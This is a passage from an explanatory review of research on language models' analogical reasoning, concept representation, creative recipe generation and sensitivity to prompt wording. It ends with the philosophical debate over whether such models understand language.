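More recent models do well on a larger set of stories. McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 a short story and 20 others to rate. The right answers illustrated the same proverb, often with different characters and settings, and some of the wrong ones superficially resembled the original. Both models rated a true analogy above a false one about 89% of the time. Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better than chance. However, the wrong stories illustrated different proverbs and were not reordered versions of the right ones,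 so a model could do well on this test and still miss a reversal of cause and effect.

Nobody seems to have published a 2026 model's score on the *ParallelPARC* distractors. *Teaching Through Analogies* (Barakat and Kochmar, 2026) reused the 310 analogies, but only to test whether software could find the matching process in a larger collection. Seven programs that compare texts by similarity found the match 88% of the time on average when given only the names of the processes. Many of the pairs may therefore be fairly close in topic, as bat echolocation and submarine sonar are.

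Barakat and Kochmar also tested 12 LLMs on a task like FAME's. The models had to pair the parts of two systems, such as an atom and the solar system. Grok-4-Fast paired every part correctly in 78% of the analogies, compared with 62% for GPT-4 in an earlier study and 86% for people. The researchers chose models partly for their low cost, so the strongest models of 2026 might match people.

### Analogies nobody has seen before

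A model may solve a familiar analogy because it has read the answer. In *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this by inventing puzzles that connect words to arbitrary symbols. In one, "square" goes with C C C, "rectangle" with c c c and "circle" with C C, and the solver must work out what goes with "oval". The answer is c c, because the stretched version of each shape gets lowercase letters. The researchers gave puzzles like this to several LLMs and to 194 people, mostly students.

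GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-405B did not differ significantly from people on the basic version. When the researchers changed the order of the rows, which does not affect the answer, people did as well as before, but all three models did significantly worse. GPT-4 had made the opposite mistake in *ParallelPARC*, where it largely ignored order that mattered.

Irrelevant words also affected the models more than they affected people. Without words, GPT-4 completed about 90% of the symbol patterns and Claude about 80%. But when the researchers put unrelated words such as "banana" and "fireplace" next to the symbols, both models did far worse than people, who mostly realized the words were useless and ignored them. As with GPT-4 and the distractors, the models could do what the task required but did not always do it when something else was present.

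In another set of puzzles, the symbols depended on the meaning of each word. Next to an animal's name, for instance, the number of symbols might equal its number of legs, while the type of symbol showed whether it was a mammal. Nobody had picked out the relevant facts in advance, so a model had to discover which ones mattered. The puzzles therefore partly answer the objection from Chalmers and colleagues. Claude 3 matched people on all four versions. GPT-4 did well except when it had to produce the right number of symbols. It also failed a simple counting check, so Musker and colleagues blame its counting more than its grasp of analogy. On one version that combined two properties, GPT-4 did better than people.

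Musker and colleagues conclude that the best models can match people on many analogy tasks but probably solve them differently. The study tested models from 2023 and 2024, and the newer ones generally did better, so current models may not have the same specific weaknesses.

### Writing word analogies

Most of these tests ask a model to recognize an analogy or complete a pattern with one intended answer. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) studied open-ended answers instead. Working at Princeton, they had six LLMs, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, complete 846 word analogies that people had completed in an earlier study. Other people then rated a large share of the answers on a seven-point scale, rather than judging them right or wrong.

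Five of the six models received higher average ratings than people, though the largest difference was only 0.18 points. For "diary is to person as crown is to ...", raters slightly preferred the models' answer, "monarch", to the best human answer, "king". No person had given more than half of the models' distinct answers to the same problem, so the models were not simply repeating common human responses.

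But the advantage disappeared when Liu and colleagues compared only people's most common answer with each model's. Two of the models scored lower than people, and the others scored about the same. People gave a wider range of answers, including many weak ones, while the models mostly repeated their most common answers. The researchers had also set the four open models to avoid their least likely words, which would have removed some bad answers.

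The study also tested an old theory of what makes a word analogy good. Researchers can represent each word as a point in space, placed according to the company it keeps in text. In the parallelogram theory, the word D that completes "A is to B as C is to D" should lie near

D = B − A + C

so that the step from C to D is the same as the step from A to B. With A = man, B = woman and C = king, the formula should lead to "queen". Liu and colleagues found that answers fitting this pattern more closely received higher ratings, whether they came from people or models.

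The pattern doesn't show that LLMs find their answers by this arithmetic, because it appeared in GloVe, a separate and much simpler set of word positions from 2014. When the researchers looked at how four of the LLMs represented the same words internally, the parallelograms predicted the ratings much less well.

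## Words, concepts and the dispute over whether language models understand

Shahaf and her co-authors have offered two explanations for why language models fall short of people. One is that the models learn from text, without the experience of the world that people draw on when they read. The other is that the models work with words and pieces of words, while people think in concepts.

### Reading as simulation

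Shahaf and five co-authors wrote *Language (Re)modelling* (Tamari, Shani and colleagues, 2020), a position paper on the role of experience. They wrote that language technology learned less efficiently than people, generalized worse and was harder to interpret. One of their examples is a story about two crates that hold boxes of apples and oranges. Someone moves apples from the first crate to the second, then removes all the apples from the second. Two question-answering programs from 2019 did better on questions about the start of the story than about its end. The text states where the fruit is at the start, but a reader has to follow each move to know where it ends up.

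In another example, Napoleon, "the head of the French Army", attacks a Russian fort. Heads and bodies move together, so a reader infers that the army probably went with him. A program for testing whether one sentence follows from another gave a high probability that the sentence about Napoleon contradicted a statement that the army had moved towards the fort.

The proposed remedy comes from embodied cognitive linguistics, a theory associated with George Lakoff and Mark Johnson. According to the theory, people understand a sentence by mentally simulating what it describes, and they understand abstract things by mapping them onto physical ones. For example, someone who says they have something "in mind" is treating the mind as a container. Tamari and colleagues use "metaphorical" and "analogical" interchangeably, so in their account analogy is part of ordinary reading.

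They sketched a system with a parser, which turns each sentence into an action, and an emulator, which works out what the action changes. A memory holds general knowledge and the current state of the story. If s(t) is that state after sentence t, and u(t) is the sentence, then

s(t) = C( s(t−1), u(t) )

where C stands for the whole process of comprehension. "Remove all apples from the second crate" therefore has a different effect depending on what came before. Their plan was to write the emulator and the general knowledge by hand at first and train only the parser, then to train the other parts too. It was a plan for future research, and the tests of existing programs were only informal checks.

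Language models have since become far better readers without following this plan. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, on a US law school admission test released after their training data ended. Kimi K2 Thinking answered all 77 questions correctly. The theory may still be right about people, and the models may use simulation too. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, cite a network that learned to represent the state of the board in a board game, although it was trained only on lists of moves. Predicting text may sometimes produce the kind of internal model that Tamari and colleagues wanted to build.

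### Tokens and concepts

*Towards Concept-Aware Large Language Models* (Shani, Vreeken and Shahaf, 2023) starts from a problem with predicting tokens. In "I can't get home for the holidays because of the ___", a model may divide its probability among "snow", "blizzard" and "weather". Each could then rank below an unrelated word, even if bad weather is the most likely reason overall. A fixed list of synonyms would not help much, because "snow" and "blizzard" are nearly interchangeable in that sentence but not in "I love eating ___ cones".

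To test how well language models capture concepts, the researchers took 100 everyday things, such as a shoe or a dog, and looked up their broader categories and narrower kinds in WordNet, a dictionary database. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sandal is a type of shoe. They gave BERT and T5, two older models, sentences to complete instead, and counted an answer as correct if the right word was among the model's 50 most likely completions. The four models identified between 30% and 83% of the broader categories, compared with 88% for people. For the narrower kinds, the models scored 43% to 60% and people scored 96%.

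The researchers also checked whether the models' answers were consistent. For example, a model that accepts that a sandal is a shoe and that a shoe is footwear should also accept that a sandal is footwear. In such cases, GPT-4 was consistent 83% of the time and GPT-3.5 88%. When GPT-4 accepted that something was true of a broad category, it accepted the same thing for the everyday object only 73% of the time. The last figure is hard to judge because such rules have exceptions (most birds fly but penguins don't) and the study gives no human score for comparison.

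The human scores on the first test came from six members of the research group, so they are only a rough guide. The GPT models may also have applied "type of" more strictly than WordNet does. They answered no to all 200 questions about random pairs, such as whether a dishwasher is a type of tent, but the correct answer to every question in the main test was yes, so a model too inclined to answer no could only lose points.

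The researchers then built a program that regroups a model's output by concept, without any further training. They tried it on BERT, and it works as follows:

1. The program starts with a sentence that has a gap, such as "I went to the parent teacher conference with my ___". It fills the gap with BERT's best suitable guess, has another model paraphrase the sentence, and removes the guess again. This gives several wordings of the same sentence.
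2. BERT lists its 100 likeliest completions for each wording. The program drops any word that appears for fewer than half of them.
3. For each remaining word, the program takes the list of numbers with which BERT represents that word in the original sentence. These numbers depend on the context, so "snow" and "blizzard" can be close together in one sentence and far apart in another.
4. The program merges the closest words into groups. One group contains "mom", "mother" and "dad", and another contains "parents" and "family".
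5. It ranks the groups by a score. If p(t) is BERT's weight for the word t and r(t) measures how often t appeared across the wordings, the score of a group is 0.7 × (the highest p in the group) + 0.3 × (the highest r in the group).

Crowd workers judged how well the completions fit 100 sentences. The words in the program's top group scored 95% on average, compared with 84% for BERT's top word. Among 282 words that only one of the two methods ranked highly, those the program favored scored 0.84 out of 1, and those BERT favored scored 0.66. BERT, for example, highly ranked "sand" as something a person might squeeze into.

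The improvement is real, but it may not come from concepts alone. The score uses the highest weight in a group, not the total, so it doesn't recombine the probability split between "mom" and "mother". Some of the gain could come from the paraphrases, which remove words that fit only one wording. Testing the paraphrases without the groups would show how much.

The method also complicates the diagnosis because it finds its groups in BERT's own representations. As Shani and colleagues acknowledge, BERT already had some of the information and wasn't using it well. In her 2024 talk *Designing Language Models to Think Like Humans*, Shani blamed models' weak grasp of concepts on training them to predict tokens. In *From Found to Designed* (2026), a paper without Shahaf, she wrote that language models contain rich concept-like information, but only implicitly. Researchers have to search for it after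 training, and much of what they find in one model does not reappear when they train the same model again from a different random start. She wants developers to build concepts into the design.

### A test with recipes

In *Cooking Up Creativity*, Mizrahi, Shani and colleagues (2025) tried working with ideas instead of tokens, using a much newer model, GPT-4o. Their system, DishCOVER, invents recipes by combining two dishes. GPT-4o first converts existing recipes into tree diagrams that show which ingredients go into which step. An algorithm then finds the shortest series of edits that would turn one tree into the other, and applies only some of them. Combining lasagna and chocolate pie this way might produce a chocolate lasagna with basil.

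This resembles structure mapping. Both recipes have a step that adds a topping, so the shortest series of edits tends to put whipped cream where the tomato sauce and cheese were. The system removes ingredients whose flavors seem to clash, judging by the taste molecules they share. It then looks for surprising combinations. The surprise of finding ingredient b in a recipe with ingredient a is

log( recipes containing a / recipes containing both a and b )

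so it is high when the two rarely occur together. The system adds up the largest of these values, keeps the trees with the highest totals, and has GPT-4o turn them back into recipes.

The researchers compared DishCOVER's recipes with ones that GPT-4o wrote directly. The judges were 48 people recruited online who cooked often and were comfortable adapting recipes, whom the paper calls experts. Among recipes that made sense, they rated DishCOVER's as more novel, by 3.53 to 3.15 when both systems had to combine the same two dishes and by 3.61 to 3.14 when the systems could invent anything. But in the open-ended task, 98% of GPT-4o's recipes counted as valuable, compared with 85% of DishCOVER's.

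GPT-4o tended to repeat itself. It put smoked paprika in 56% of its open-ended recipes, although fewer than 1% of the original recipes contained any. When it had to combine muffins with orange salad, it wrote a recipe that made the two separately and served them together.

This shows a weakness in what GPT-4o writes when simply asked for creative recipes, but not that it lacks an ability. DishCOVER generated up to 5,600 trees for each pair of dishes and kept the five most surprising, while GPT-4o had no chance to generate thousands of ideas and discard most. The researchers did try to help GPT-4o by writing 100 prompts for each experiment and choosing the one that gave the most creative results. A fairer test would have GPT-4o write thousands of recipes directly and select among them with the same formula. If DishCOVER still did better, the trees would explain its advantage.

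The system's success also does not show that it understands food. The editing algorithm has no information about why a chocolate lasagna is odd. Like FAME, which solved analogies well once it had the relations, it gets good results from a simple procedure because a language model has already put the material into a useful form.

### Changing the instruction

The choice among 100 prompts followed a method from an earlier paper by some of the same people. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) investigated how much a model's score depends on the wording of the instruction. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite instructions for simple language tasks and harder reasoning tasks, checked the rewrites by hand, and typically ended up with around 200 wordings per task. The study covered 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million answers, each from one model to one example under one wording.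 Sixteen of the models were small open ones, and four OpenAI models were tested in a smaller experiment.

Small changes to a prompt sometimes had large effects on accuracy. Flan-T5-XL, a model with 3 billion parameters, succeeded 19% of the time when asked to write a word that "excludes" a given letter, and 81% when the verb was "lacks". The same change lowered the score of a smaller model in the same family from 54% to 12%. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 4% to 70% on a question about which of two words is longer when the researchers put quotation marks around the words.

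Rankings changed too. The researchers measured agreement between wordings with Kendall's W:

W = 12S / ( m²(n³ − n) )

Here m is the number of wordings and n the number of models. To get S, they added up each model's ranks across all the wordings and measured how far these totals were from their average. W is 1 if the models rank in the same order with every wording and close to 0 if the rankings have little in common. W was between 0.27 and 0.54 on the ten simple language tasks, and between 0.63 and 0.87 on 15 of the harder ones. On one task, a model ranked first with one wording and ninth with another.

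Two of those 15 harder tasks concern humor or sarcasm. In one, the model picks the funniest misspelling of a famous name, and in the other it picks the sarcastic sentence from a pair. Both were among the four tasks on which the wording made no statistically significant difference. That is mildly reassuring for humor tests, though with only 11 models the experiment could have missed a difference.

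Mizrahi and colleagues recommend reporting a model's best score across many wordings as well as its average. They also combine the two:

combined score = best × ( 1 − (best − average) )

On a rhyming task, the model Falcon scored 0.74 with the best prompt wording but averaged only 0.17 across wordings, for a combined score of about 0.32. The best score is evidence that Falcon could often find the rhyme, but the low average shows that users could not rely on it to do so. The result of a single prompt therefore doesn't show that a model lacks an ability or that it has a robust one.

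Later work suggests that part of this effect came from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, noted that rigid scoring can mark a correct answer wrong because of its format. With one such method, the model Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across 12 prompts. When another language model judged the answers, accuracy hardly changed from prompt to prompt. The 2024 study used exact matching on many of its tasks, so some of its variation may have had the same cause. But when people checked a sample of answers for Hua and colleagues, the prompt still affected whether the model was right on 27% of the questions.

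Newer models vary less, at least on multiple-choice tests. In Ku's study, GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8% on ten older law school tests across three very different prompts. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that the worst of several paraphrases lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of only 0.38 percentage points, and GPT-5's by 5.66 points when GPT-5 did very little reasoning before answering. Typing errors and similar changes lowered both models' scores more.

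Jokes and recipes have no answer key, so researchers often ask a language model to grade them. The wording of the grader's instructions then also matters. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a task on which GPT-4o ranked from first to third among four models, depending on how researchers phrased those instructions. Results for creative writing may still be fairly stable. *AlienBench* (2026) reports that when a request to describe a creature from another planet was reworded, most pairs of wordings produced more similar rankings of the models than chance would predict.

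### What a joke or an analogy could settle

People would still disagree about whether the model understands even if the test were perfectly reliable. Shahaf's papers do not take a side. Tamari and colleagues assume that a system understands the story about crates if it can correctly answer any question about it. Shani and colleagues write that models' understanding of concepts is limited, which treats understanding as a matter of degree. These are working assumptions for research, and neither paper argues that a machine could or could not understand in principle.

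Roni Katzir, a linguist at Tel Aviv University, is much more definite. In a 2023 Calcalist interview, *ChatGPT isn't even close to being intelligent*, he said that current models collect statistics about texts without knowing what the texts are about. He pointed out that children learn a language from far less data than models need. Any Hebrew-speaking child accepts the Hebrew for "The boy Dina saw yesterday and Yossi will meet tomorrow is Danny" but rejects the version with "you" after "saw". The models he and his colleagues tested preferred the bad version. Katzir accepts that models could learn the difference from enough text, and that machines might one day be intelligent.

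Katzir also compares language models to airplanes, which are useful but don't explain how birds fly. He still held this view in 2026, when he told an audience of linguists that science aims to explain, not to approximate surface frequencies (*Linguistics, LLMs, and the inference to the best explanation*). *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), by other linguists, similarly argues that human language works in a fundamentally different way from these models.

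The airplane comparison supports only part of what Katzir said in the interview. An airplane flies even though it doesn't explain how birds fly, and a model could likewise understand jokes even if linguists could learn nothing about people from it. Katzir's 2023 academic paper, *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, defends the narrower claim in its title. No score on a joke test could refute that claim, because two systems can give the same answers for different reasons.

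His claim that models are bad at finding generalizations is easier to test. New jokes and analogies are good tests of it, and Claude 3 matched people on some of the invented puzzles that Musker and colleagues used. To test his point about children, however, researchers would have to train a model on about as much language as a child hears.

Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, warned in 2022 against saying that a language model knows an answer or understands a question as a person would. As van Dijk and colleagues summarize his argument, someone who asks a model for the capital of the Netherlands is really asking which word is likely to come next, given the patterns in its training data.

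The concept study shows why the warning is useful. Shani and colleagues write that they checked whether models "believe" a statement, but for BERT this meant only that a certain word was among its 50 most likely completions. A joke test can't prove Shanahan right or wrong, since a model that predicts words could in principle get any score. It does let researchers replace a vague word with a precise result, such as how often a model matched the right caption to a cartoon.

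Van Dijk and colleagues reply that the way a model learns does not limit what it learns. To get better at predicting words, a model may come to represent grammar, or relations between cities and countries. They also question what critics mean by "real" understanding. Critics often cite the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, in which a person in a room who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules in a book. Someone outside the room could not tell this person from a Chinese speaker. With a good enough book, the person would also pass any joke test, so such tests can never be enough to show understanding for anyone who accepts Searle's conclusion that the person does not understand Chinese.

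Van Dijk and colleagues prefer a pragmatic view, which draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Nobody can observe another person's understanding directly. When someone runs toward a bus stop, people say that the runner wants to catch the bus, because this helps them predict what the runner will do next. Similarly, it can make sense to say that a model understands something if that helps people predict and use the model.

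On this view, joke and analogy tests are most informative because they show where assuming that a model understands leads to wrong predictions. Someone who assumed that GPT-4 understood analogies as people do would have expected it to reject the submarine that interprets an echo before sending out any sound, and would usually have been wrong. The same assumption would have predicted its answers well for paragraphs on unrelated subjects. Van Dijk and colleagues also recommend asking each question several times and in several wordings, much as Mizrahi and colleagues do.

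On the pragmatic view, whether a model understands can depend on who is asking. An inventor may find it useful to say that a search engine understands analogies, while a psychologist who wants a theory that also fits the human brain may not. Researchers can look inside a model in far more detail than inside a person, so they don't have to rely only on its answers. But as Shani wrote in 2026, they still lack criteria for telling a concept the model genuinely represents from a pattern that only correlates with it.
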